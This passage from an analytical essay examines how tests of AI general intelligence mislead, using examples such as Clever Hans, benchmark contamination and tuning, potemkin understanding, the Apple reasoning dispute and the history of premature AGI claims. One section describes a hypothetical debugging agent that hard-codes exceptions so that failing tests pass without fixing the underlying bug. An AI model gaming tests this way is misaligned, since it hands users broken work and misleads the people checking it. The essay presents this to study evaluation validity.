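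Deutsch argues in his essay that prehistoric people had the same mental potential as we do, yet almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation, nobody invented anything. He believes that their cultures trained them from childhood to dread new behaviour, which is speculative, but the long stagnation needs some explanation. An observer waiting for a discovery could have watched generations of intelligent people without recognising their intelligence. Training could also suppress a machine's originality, just as it can make a model stop exploring.

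Neither Altman nor Hassabis said that a system must pass his test to count as an AGI. We can therefore treat a great discovery as strong evidence that a system is an AGI, and failure to make one as only weak evidence that it isn't. The strength of the evidence from a discovery depends on whether a less general system could have made it. Yudkowsky says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more than any other mathematical result, as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. The proof came more than twenty years earlier than Tao had guessed. We can't tell from the proof alone whether AI has become more general than he expected or the proof required less generality than people assumed.

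### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize sees this year's proofs as evidence of a more limited ability. Faisal reports its view that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, using abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will target what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. It hopes to launch the test in the first quarter of 2027.

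Invention is awkward to mark because a system can pass by finding a solution the designers already had in mind, and if they had none, someone has to judge every answer. The designers could avoid both problems by scoring only what an invention achieves. For example, a player might have to build a bridge from odd parts and be scored on how much weight it could carry, however strange the design.

If ARC Prize can find small inventions that ordinary people can make in twenty minutes, an AI system's failure on ARC-AGI-4 would be much better evidence that it lacks an ability than its failure to solve quantum gravity.

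## Why do tests mislead in both directions?

However well ARC Prize designs its next test, some systems may pass without the ability it is meant to measure, and others may fail despite having it. Researchers have encountered the causes of both errors many times when testing animals and machines.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way of passing a test without using the ability the test was built to detect. The best-known example is Hans, a horse that a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten showed to crowds in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to add, read, use a calendar and recognise musical notes. *Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained how Hans did it.

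Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He held up numbered cards and asked Hans to tap the number. Hans was right 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the number, but only 8 per cent when nobody present could see the card. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew the answer.

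Hans evidently needed somebody who knew the answer. To test whether he also needed to see that person, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans gave the right answer 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent of the time when he couldn't. Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without realising it, and he stopped.

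Von Osten wasn't cheating, and his own experiments had misled him. He thought Hans could hear questions that people asked only in their minds, so he tried to block the sound, for example with ear-muffs. Hans then gave the wrong answer in 95 per cent of the tests. In 28 tests where von Osten thought the sound could get through, Hans was always right. But when Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans got some answers right even with his ears supposedly blocked. Hans had probably been reacting to what von Osten expected.

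Poor controls made the error harder to find. Von Osten's first blinders were so small that in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72 per cent of those right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. Counting them this way raises the success rate with an unseen questioner from 24 to about 53 per cent, which looks like proof that Hans didn't need to see anyone.

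Machines find shortcuts too. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks in an airline booking test. The test checks the final state of the bookings, and the agent ought to refuse some requests, so doing nothing counts as success on those. An agent that scored 50 per cent might have completed only 12 of every 62 tasks that required action.

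*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes two hypothetical software-debugging agents that must fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. Agent A adds special instructions for the cases that failed. Agent B works out what kind of mistake caused the failures and corrects it. Both pass every test, so they get the same score.

Suppose the program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and fails a test for 1900, which wasn't one. Agent A could add an exception for 1900. Agent B could add the actual rule, that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Both repairs would get the same score, but A's program would get 2100 wrong. Testers could tell them apart by reading the code or by trying years that neither agent had seen. Cherep and colleagues recommend studying the sequence of an agent's actions and changing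 its surroundings, much as Pfungst did with the blinders.

### Contamination and tuning

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes the test questions or close variants of them. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, though the site classed them all as easy. If the old and recent problems were equally hard, the chance of all ten successes falling on the old ones was about 1 in 185,000.

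Contamination doesn't always matter this much. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular mathematics test. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Dismissing those models' original scores as memorisation would have been a false negative. New questions are the best way to check whether contamination explains a score, but they soon become contaminated too.

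Developers can also raise a score without seeing the questions, by tuning a system to what the test rewards. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that laboratories optimise their models for known benchmarks and designers build new benchmarks around what the models can do, creating a feedback loop that human testing lacks.

One clear case is LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversation, which reached second place. The public version later came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Trying many versions inflates the best score even if they are all equally good. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points either way, the highest of 27 scores will on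 average be about 20 points too high.

### When a machine takes a human exam

Even if a system passes an exam on questions it has never seen, the result could mean less than it would for a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people make only a few of the possible mistakes. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

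"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. A "keystone" is a smallest possible set of examples for which every mistaken human interpretation gets at least one wrong. A person who gets them all right must therefore have the correct interpretation. But a machine that can misunderstand the concept in ways no person does might get the whole keystone right and other examples wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

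In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. To find out how common this was, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could recognise examples, produce one that met certain conditions, and edit one. The models failed about 40 per cent of the time at each of the last two tasks.

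Mancoridis and colleagues report that models failed at recognising examples 55 per cent of the time, but they scaled this figure so that guessing would count as a 100 per cent failure rate. Since guessing gets half of these questions wrong, the models actually got about 28 per cent wrong.

The rates would be easier to interpret if we knew how often people who can define these concepts make the same mistakes. Many students can define a sunk cost and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, not with scores from people. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Anyone who uses a human exam to judge a machine has to show that the machine's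 misunderstandings resemble ours, or test directly whether it can use what it knows.

### Do abilities go together in machines?

Exams are also informative about people because human abilities correlate. A person with a large vocabulary tends to be better than average at remembering things and at solving puzzles with shapes. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the typical correlation between two tests of mental ability as 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who does better than 84 per cent of people on one test can expect to do better than about 69 per cent on another. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a "general factor", a single number for each person that accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

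The same correlations need not hold for machines. A pocket calculator, for example, can do arithmetic but can't use language. Ilić and Gignac therefore measured the correlations between scores on 12 tests across 591 language models. All were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 156 models and 10 benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75 per cent.

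So a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, and more reliably than a person would. But the general factor doesn't show that any of the models is an AGI, because it describes how models differ from one another, whatever their level. The correlations could be just as high if every model did badly on every test, but some did slightly better than others on all of them.

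The tests were also rather similar. The three measures of specialised knowledge correlated almost perfectly. No test measured spatial ability, which is one reason Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence. Long tests probably raised the correlations too, because chance affects their scores less. The average correlation was 0.63 among tests with 52 questions or fewer. Other researchers have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports separate factors for reasoning and language modelling, the skill of predicting text.

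Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why the scores rise together. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. In the same way, rich schools may have both better orchestras and better football teams than poor ones, even though playing the violin doesn't help with football.

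Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds slight evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the largest pattern in its data was that some models were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. These were mostly Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on agents that write software. Epoch AI also finds a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, but warns that comparing old models with new ones inflates such correlations, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything.

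*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tried to remove this effect. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, and for 77 per cent after the analysis subtracted the general improvement over time. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length. The fall suggests that models were becoming more specialised, but the last group contained only four models. If the fall is real, a good score in one field now predicts scores in other fields less reliably than it did in 2023.

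### Adding up test results

No single test covers everything, so people often support claims of generality with a list of results. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that each result can support a sound conclusion without the conclusions together supporting the claim of generality.

One of his examples concerns legal research. A model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in another system's drafts. Both results are correct, but they don't show that drafts checked by lawyers will be reliable. The first study didn't test searching, and the lawyers in the second were looking for invented cases rather than missing ones. If a system missed an important case in a fifth of its searches, a fifth of the finished documents would be defective.

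Combining results can fail even when the studies concern the same systems and the same documents. Suppose a strong system makes 10 errors in a hundred drafts, a weak one makes 40, and reviewers catch 45 of the 50, or 90 per cent. Applying that rate to both systems would leave one error in the strong system's drafts and four in the weak system's. But the strong system's errors may be harder to spot. If reviewers caught only 6 of its 10 errors and 39 of the weak system's 40, four errors would remain in the strong system's drafts and one in the weak system's, so the system with the better test score would produce worse finished work.

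Reynolds applies the same reasoning to AGI. We would expect a generally intelligent system to succeed in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning, but so might a system that does well only on short tasks with familiar formats and all the information supplied. Adding a medical test in the same format wouldn't distinguish between the two, but a long task with missing information might. The number of subjects tested therefore matters less than whether the tests differ in ways that might make a narrower system fail.

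### Able systems that fail

People credited the horse Pfungst studied with an ability it didn't have. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes the opposite mistake in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016). Researchers put food out of an elephant's reach and gave it sticks, but it didn't use them to get the food. An elephant has to hold a stick in its trunk, which is also its nose, so holding one makes it harder to find food by smell. When researchers gave an elephant called Kandula a box instead, he pushed it under the food and stood on it. Cherep and colleagues conclude from de Waal's work that failing to detect an ability doesn't prove its absence.

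A poorly chosen prompt can hide a language model's ability. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) found that a version of GPT-3 solved 17.7 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems, but 78.7 per cent when they added the words "Let's think step by step". The added words contain no arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. If they had carried information about the answers, as the questioners' head movements did for Hans, the higher score would have been worthless as evidence of that ability.

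The best-known dispute about false negatives began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). They tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 discs, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

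The models did well on the easier puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that point, they began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had reached a fundamental limit on their reasoning.

Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listing Anthropic's model Claude as an author. The reply makes three main objections:

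- The models had to write out every move, and the test limited them to about 64,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). At roughly ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 discs or more wouldn't fit.
- In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this puzzle has no solution, but the test still counted the models' answers as failures.
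- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, several models wrote one correctly.

Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about the river crossing is plainly right. The objection about programs is weaker because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have reproduced the program from memory. Accepting the program as proof of reasoning would therefore risk a false positive.

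The limit on length cannot explain all the failures either. A solution for 8 discs has 255 moves and needs only about 2,500 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, and the models still had trouble at around 8 discs. When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, however, the models solved versions with more than a hundred pairs.

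All-or-nothing scoring may also have made the decline look more sudden than it was. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, however many discs there are, will complete 8 discs without a mistake about 77 per cent of the time, 10 discs about 36 per cent of the time, and 15 discs practically never. A person writing out the 32,767 moves for 15 discs by hand would probably slip somewhere too, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't understand the puzzle. She would also want to use a computer. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave models a scratchpad and let them run code, and the reasoning models then did better than comparable models without reasoning at every level of difficulty.

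The Apple researchers found a real weakness in the models of 2025, which made mistakes when carrying out long procedures without tools. But the results didn't show a fundamental limit on reasoning, because the tests also included impossible puzzles and limited the length of answers. Similarly, the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 made models play without access to their earlier reasoning, so their scores reflected that restriction as well as the difficulty of the games.

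### How much does another test add?

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new system is generally intelligent. A test passes 95 per cent of generally intelligent systems and 20 per cent of other systems.

Among 2,000 such systems, 95 of the 100 general ones would pass, and so would 380 of the other 1,900. Only 95 of the 475 passes would be correct, so a pass raises the probability of general intelligence from 5 to 20 per cent.

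The observer then gives the 475 systems a second test with the same error rates. How much the observer learns from it depends on why the 380 passed the first test.

| Second test | General systems that pass both | Other systems that pass both | Probability of general intelligence after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 90 | 76 | 54% |
| Shares part of the first test's flaw | 90 | 228 | 28% |
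| Repeats the first test exactly | 95 | 380 | 20% |

If the tests are independent, a fifth of the 380 pass again, and the probability rises to about 54 per cent. A third independent test would raise it to about 85 per cent. But if all 380 passed by a shortcut that works just as well on the second test, they all pass again, and the probability stays at 20 per cent however many more tests of that kind the observer gives. In the middle row, the shortcut lets 60 per cent of them pass again.

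Agreement between observers can be equally uninformative. Everyone in von Osten's courtyard could agree that Hans had tapped the right number, but more witnesses would not have shown whether he could do arithmetic. Caban makes the same point about AI tests in which several judges score a conversation with a simulated user. If the simulated user doesn't behave like a real one, the judges will be agreeing about a conversation that wouldn't have happened with a real user.

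Flaws shared between tests can make failures misleading too. A system that fails the first test almost certainly isn't generally intelligent, because only 5 of the 1,525 systems that fail are general. But if an obstacle such as a missing tool made half of the general systems fail, 50 of the 1,570 failures would be general, or about 3 per cent. The observer's estimate would barely drop from the original 5 per cent, and ten more failures with the same tool missing might not lower it any further.

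It is a mistake to count curiosity, good questions and the pursuit of goals as three separate pieces of evidence of general intelligence without asking what else could produce them. A language model may sound curious, ask thoughtful questions and talk about its ambitions because people do all three in the text it learned from. If so, we learn little more from observing all three than from observing one.

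Winning an unfamiliar game and proving a theorem in Lean require very different knowledge, but a computer can check success in both. A system that was good only at problems a computer can check could therefore do both. An observer would learn more from a single task without such a check, such as calming an angry customer, than from another ten games.

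## Why has success been declared too early so often?

Since the 1950s, well-informed people have repeatedly said that machines could already think, understand language or feel. Histories of AI often mix these declarations with forecasts of what machines will be able to do by a certain date. A forecaster can judge existing machines correctly and still overestimate the pace of progress, whereas someone who makes a false declaration has misjudged a machine that already exists. False declarations are therefore better evidence of how observers misjudge machines.

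Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, was too optimistic about the future of AI but did not overrate the machines of his own day. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He described existing machines only as "beginnings" that could play games and handle some ordinary language, according to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a review written for a charitable funder.

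### Simon's thinking machines

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner talk to the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until, "in a visible future", it matched the range of the human mind. He was therefore predicting general intelligence, not saying that machines already had it.

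Simon's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw. It searched for proofs using rules of thumb, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that one proof was more elegant than the original, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* wouldn't publish a paper with the program as co-author. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention other programs that designed small electric motors and composed music. Simon warned his listeners that successful examples were "still very few".

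In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus points out that another program, by Hao Wang, proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without any rules of thumb. Proving them therefore didn't require the intuition and insight that Simon thought computers could now have.

Dreyfus also traced how a modest report about chess grew into larger claims as people repeated it. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a chess program that still had bugs but was "good in the opening". The next year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. At the same meeting, the philosopher Michael Scriven said machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

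Some colleagues objected at the time. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, quotes the mathematician Richard Bellman, who called Simon and Newell's statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists should warn society about developments they thought were only ten years away.

Simon's forecasts were wrong mostly about dates. He expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He also expected a computer to discover and prove an important theorem within ten years, which computers had certainly done by 2026.

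### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Nobody had built one yet, so an ordinary computer simulated it. After 30 to 40 examples, the simulated machine had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view. In one run it was right 97 times out of 100.

The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence", as Mitchell recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). This was a forecast, though people often cite it as a premature claim of success. The *New Yorker* came closer to declaring success when it called the perceptron "capable of what amounts to original thought", although the same article mentioned that nobody had built one.

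The perceptron had learned much less than a child who can tell left from right. It sorted pictures by which of its light sensors they covered. Squares on the left cover many of the same sensors, and few of the sensors that squares on the right cover. If the demonstration had used squares and triangles of similar size, scattered at random, the machine would have had trouble telling them apart. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not solve certain kinds of problem.

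Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He wrote that his main aim was to understand the brain, not to invent devices for artificial intelligence. But some of the excitement came from Rosenblatt himself. Rosenblatt (1958) had told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The same article said that the theory was in its infancy and that practical applications were not imminent, but these warnings were less newsworthy.

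### ELIZA, Eugene Goostman and LaMDA

Later declarations of success were based on conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, the keyword-matching program that Jones and Bergen later included in their Turing tests. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going by turning a patient's remarks into questions.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described the reactions to his program ELIZA that alarmed him. Some psychiatrists thought it could develop into an automatic form of therapy. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after typing a few remarks to it she asked him to leave the room. Other people believed that ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language, although Weizenbaum had argued that there was no general solution. He concluded that brief contact with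 a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The secretary's request is weaker evidence of delusion than Weizenbaum suggests. She may have wanted privacy because her remarks were personal, just as people hide their diaries without thinking the paper understands them. People who believed ELIZA understood language were clearly mistaken, as anyone could discover by reading its short list of rules. The "ELIZA effect" now refers to the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words seem apt.

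In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and 10 of 30 judges took it for a person after five-minute conversations. The organisers required a success rate above 30 per cent, a figure from Turing's forecast, so the program would have failed if one more judge had identified it. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it suggested three. Its character gave judges an excuse for bad answers, since a boy writing in a foreign language might misunderstand a question.

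In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, thought the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. Its replies to him had included a statement that being switched off would be like death. Google said its reviewers had found no good evidence of sentience, and it dismissed Lemoine the following month. He had inferred a mind from fluent talk, though he hadn't claimed that LaMDA could do everything a person can.

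Lemoine's questions made LaMDA's answers weaker evidence that it was sentient. In the conversation he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. Soon afterwards, the writer Janelle Shane asked another language model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel, and it described running around and playing all day. Her experiment shows that a model may answer as if a question's assumptions were true, so LaMDA could have given the same answers whether or not it had feelings.

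### GPT-4 and o3

Researchers still argue about two more recent claims. In March 2023 a Microsoft team published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on tests of an early version of GPT-4. The model wrote code that drew a recognisable unicorn, and explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The team judged its results "strikingly close to human-level performance" (quoted in The Conversation) and concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI.

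The paper also described serious weaknesses, such as poor planning and an inability to learn from experience after training. Critics complained that outsiders couldn't test the same version of the model or inspect its training data, and that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig went further than Microsoft's team. In an essay that Musser describes, they declared that AGI had arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

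When OpenAI released its model o3 on 16 April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He suggested that readers ask it many questions and consider how much smarter they had expected an AGI to be. A few days later, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School described o3's abilities as uneven. It could do impressive professional work but failed a changed version of an old riddle. In the original, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because she is his mother. In Mollick's version, the surgeon can operate, so there is nothing to explain, but o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

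Unlike the systems in the earlier claims, GPT-4 and o3 had a wide range of abilities. Critics mainly dispute whether those abilities were wide-ranging or reliable enough. Morris and colleagues graded the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but weak, so the Microsoft team's description was reasonable on their scale. Both claims were premature by ARC Prize's definition. Nearly a year after Cowen's post, the best language model scored only 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

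### The first-step fallacy

One cause of premature declarations is that quick progress on the easiest problems makes the whole task seem nearly finished. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel identified this cause while working on machine translation. Early programs could replace words with their equivalents in another language, and researchers quickly solved many of the remaining problems. According to Dreyfus, Bar-Hillel recalled that this made a working system seem "just around the corner", although they had solved only the easiest problems. Over the following decade, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation, with disappointing results.

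One of Bar-Hillel's examples shows why the remaining problems were so hard. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, a program has to translate the sentence "The box was in the pen." To translate "pen" correctly, it has to know that a toy box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen, and a bigger dictionary wouldn't supply that fact. Bar-Hillel argued that getting a machine to do a task badly is usually a small step, and that most of the work is in getting from there to doing it well. He called the failure to see this the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compares it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky.

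The fallacy is to treat early success as proof that the same approach will eventually reach the goal, though sometimes that approach does achieve a lot. Mechanical dictionaries contributed little to modern translation systems, which learn from huge amounts of text, but the perceptron was an early form of the neural networks inside today's language models. In 1958 both looked promising, and nobody could have known which would lead to more progress.

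Dreyfus went too far when he said in 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. Bar-Hillel's argument limits what we can conclude from an early success, but it gives no reason to expect later failure. Language models can now easily tell which kind of pen is meant in his example sentence, "The box was in the pen."

### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) pointed out that programmers could mislead themselves with the names they chose. Calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" assumes what the programmer ought to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the part "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince people that G0034 understands something.

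Newell and Simon called one of their programs the General Problem Solver. According to Dreyfus, it solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that they abandoned it as too ambitious in 1967. A newspaper reader could easily think the name described what the program did rather than what they hoped to build.

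Mitchell applies McDermott's argument to tests. After machines outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and a "reading comprehension" benchmark, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks covered only narrow forms of question answering and reading comprehension, and machines could often find shortcuts.

We can also call Pathak and colleagues' "intrinsic curiosity module" a "prediction-error reward". We still have to explain how it helped a program find its way through a maze, but the new name no longer suggests that the program wanted to know what was round the corner.

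A modest name can also mislead. "Autocomplete" is a fair description of the task on which developers first train language models, which is predicting text. But it makes a model sound incapable of solving a new mathematical problem, just as the name "UNDERSTAND" makes a program sound capable of understanding. Only tests can show what either system can do.

### Signs that work for people

Many early researchers thought chess would reveal the essence of intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that these scientists believed general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add that someone should have paid attention to the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional.

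Chess seemed a good test of intelligence partly because it is hard for people. But people find it easy to recognise a face or walk down a busy street only because much of the work is unconscious. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play draughts at an adult level than to make them perceive and move like a one-year-old. Mitchell argues that we underestimate what a machine still lacks because we understand our own abilities poorly.

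Mistaking skill at one task for general ability does little harm when we judge people, because anyone who plays good chess can also recognise a chair, but a chess program may not be able to.

Fluent talk misleads us in a similar way. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* suggests that we are tempted to see a mind in computers because they often produce words, as we do when we think. Before ELIZA, only people had ever replied to a remark in sensible English, so it was reasonable to take such replies as a sign of understanding. Once a simple program could sometimes do the same, they became much weaker evidence. Weizenbaum's secretary had talked with the program for only a few minutes, so she probably still judged its replies by her lifetime of experience with people.

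### Money and attention

Researchers also had reasons to exaggerate. Garvey quotes Moravec's memory of "a web of increasing exaggeration" around 1970. Researchers had promised too much to ARPA, the US defence agency that funded much of their work, and felt that their next proposal couldn't promise less, so they promised more. Patrick Winston of MIT gave a similar account in 1982, according to Muehlhauser.

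Garvey thinks Simon and Newell's talk helped persuade ARPA to start funding AI. That may be true, but the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik six weeks earlier, so the American government would probably have spent heavily on computing anyway.

Researchers could win support by pointing to rival countries' ambitions as well as by making promises. In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned that Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project threatened American leadership, and the United States soon began large programmes of its own. Weizenbaum pointed out in a review that, according to American researchers, what Japan now hoped to build had been close to completion 25 years earlier.

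Critics had interests too. Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky wrote about the perceptron's limits partly because neural networks were attracting money and effort they thought misdirected. Funding for neural networks then "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a leading textbook quoted by Muehlhauser. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but many people took them as evidence against neural networks in general, including more complex ones to which the proofs didn't apply. That false negative may have delayed the methods behind today's AI by years.

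Money and attention can't explain every declaration. Lemoine lost his job, and Cowen had no obvious financial reason to praise o3. A sincere observer can make the same mistake as a salesman, so having nothing to gain doesn't make someone right.

### How optimistic were early researchers?

Some of the best-known examples of early overconfidence are less certain than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated what the robot Shakey could do. The Conversation attributes the forecast to Minsky without mentioning his denial.

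Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But he added that people would keep an advantage in some jobs, such as those involving rough terrain or face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. Still, Simon's other forecasts suggest he expected very rapid progress.

In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. More than half expected such machines by 2022, which was probably too early. But the most common answer, more than 50 years, was also the most cautious one available, and it can't be proved wrong by such machines arriving late.

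Muehlhauser also concludes that the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, not human-level AI. Researchers warned of an "AI winter" in 1984, when enthusiasm was near its height. People remembered the boldest remarks, but most researchers published no opinion about when general intelligence would arrive, so the field as a whole has not spent seventy years announcing it.

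### Moving goalposts

AI researchers complain that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. According to American Heritage, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, most people concluded that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations. Weizenbaum described the same reaction in his 1966 paper on ELIZA. Once someone explains how a program works, he wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops calling it intelligent.

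Sometimes the observer is right to change the test. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that only a general intelligence could play chess like a world champion. Deep Blue played at that level but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Doctors likewise stop treating a symptom as proof of a disease when they find it in healthy people.

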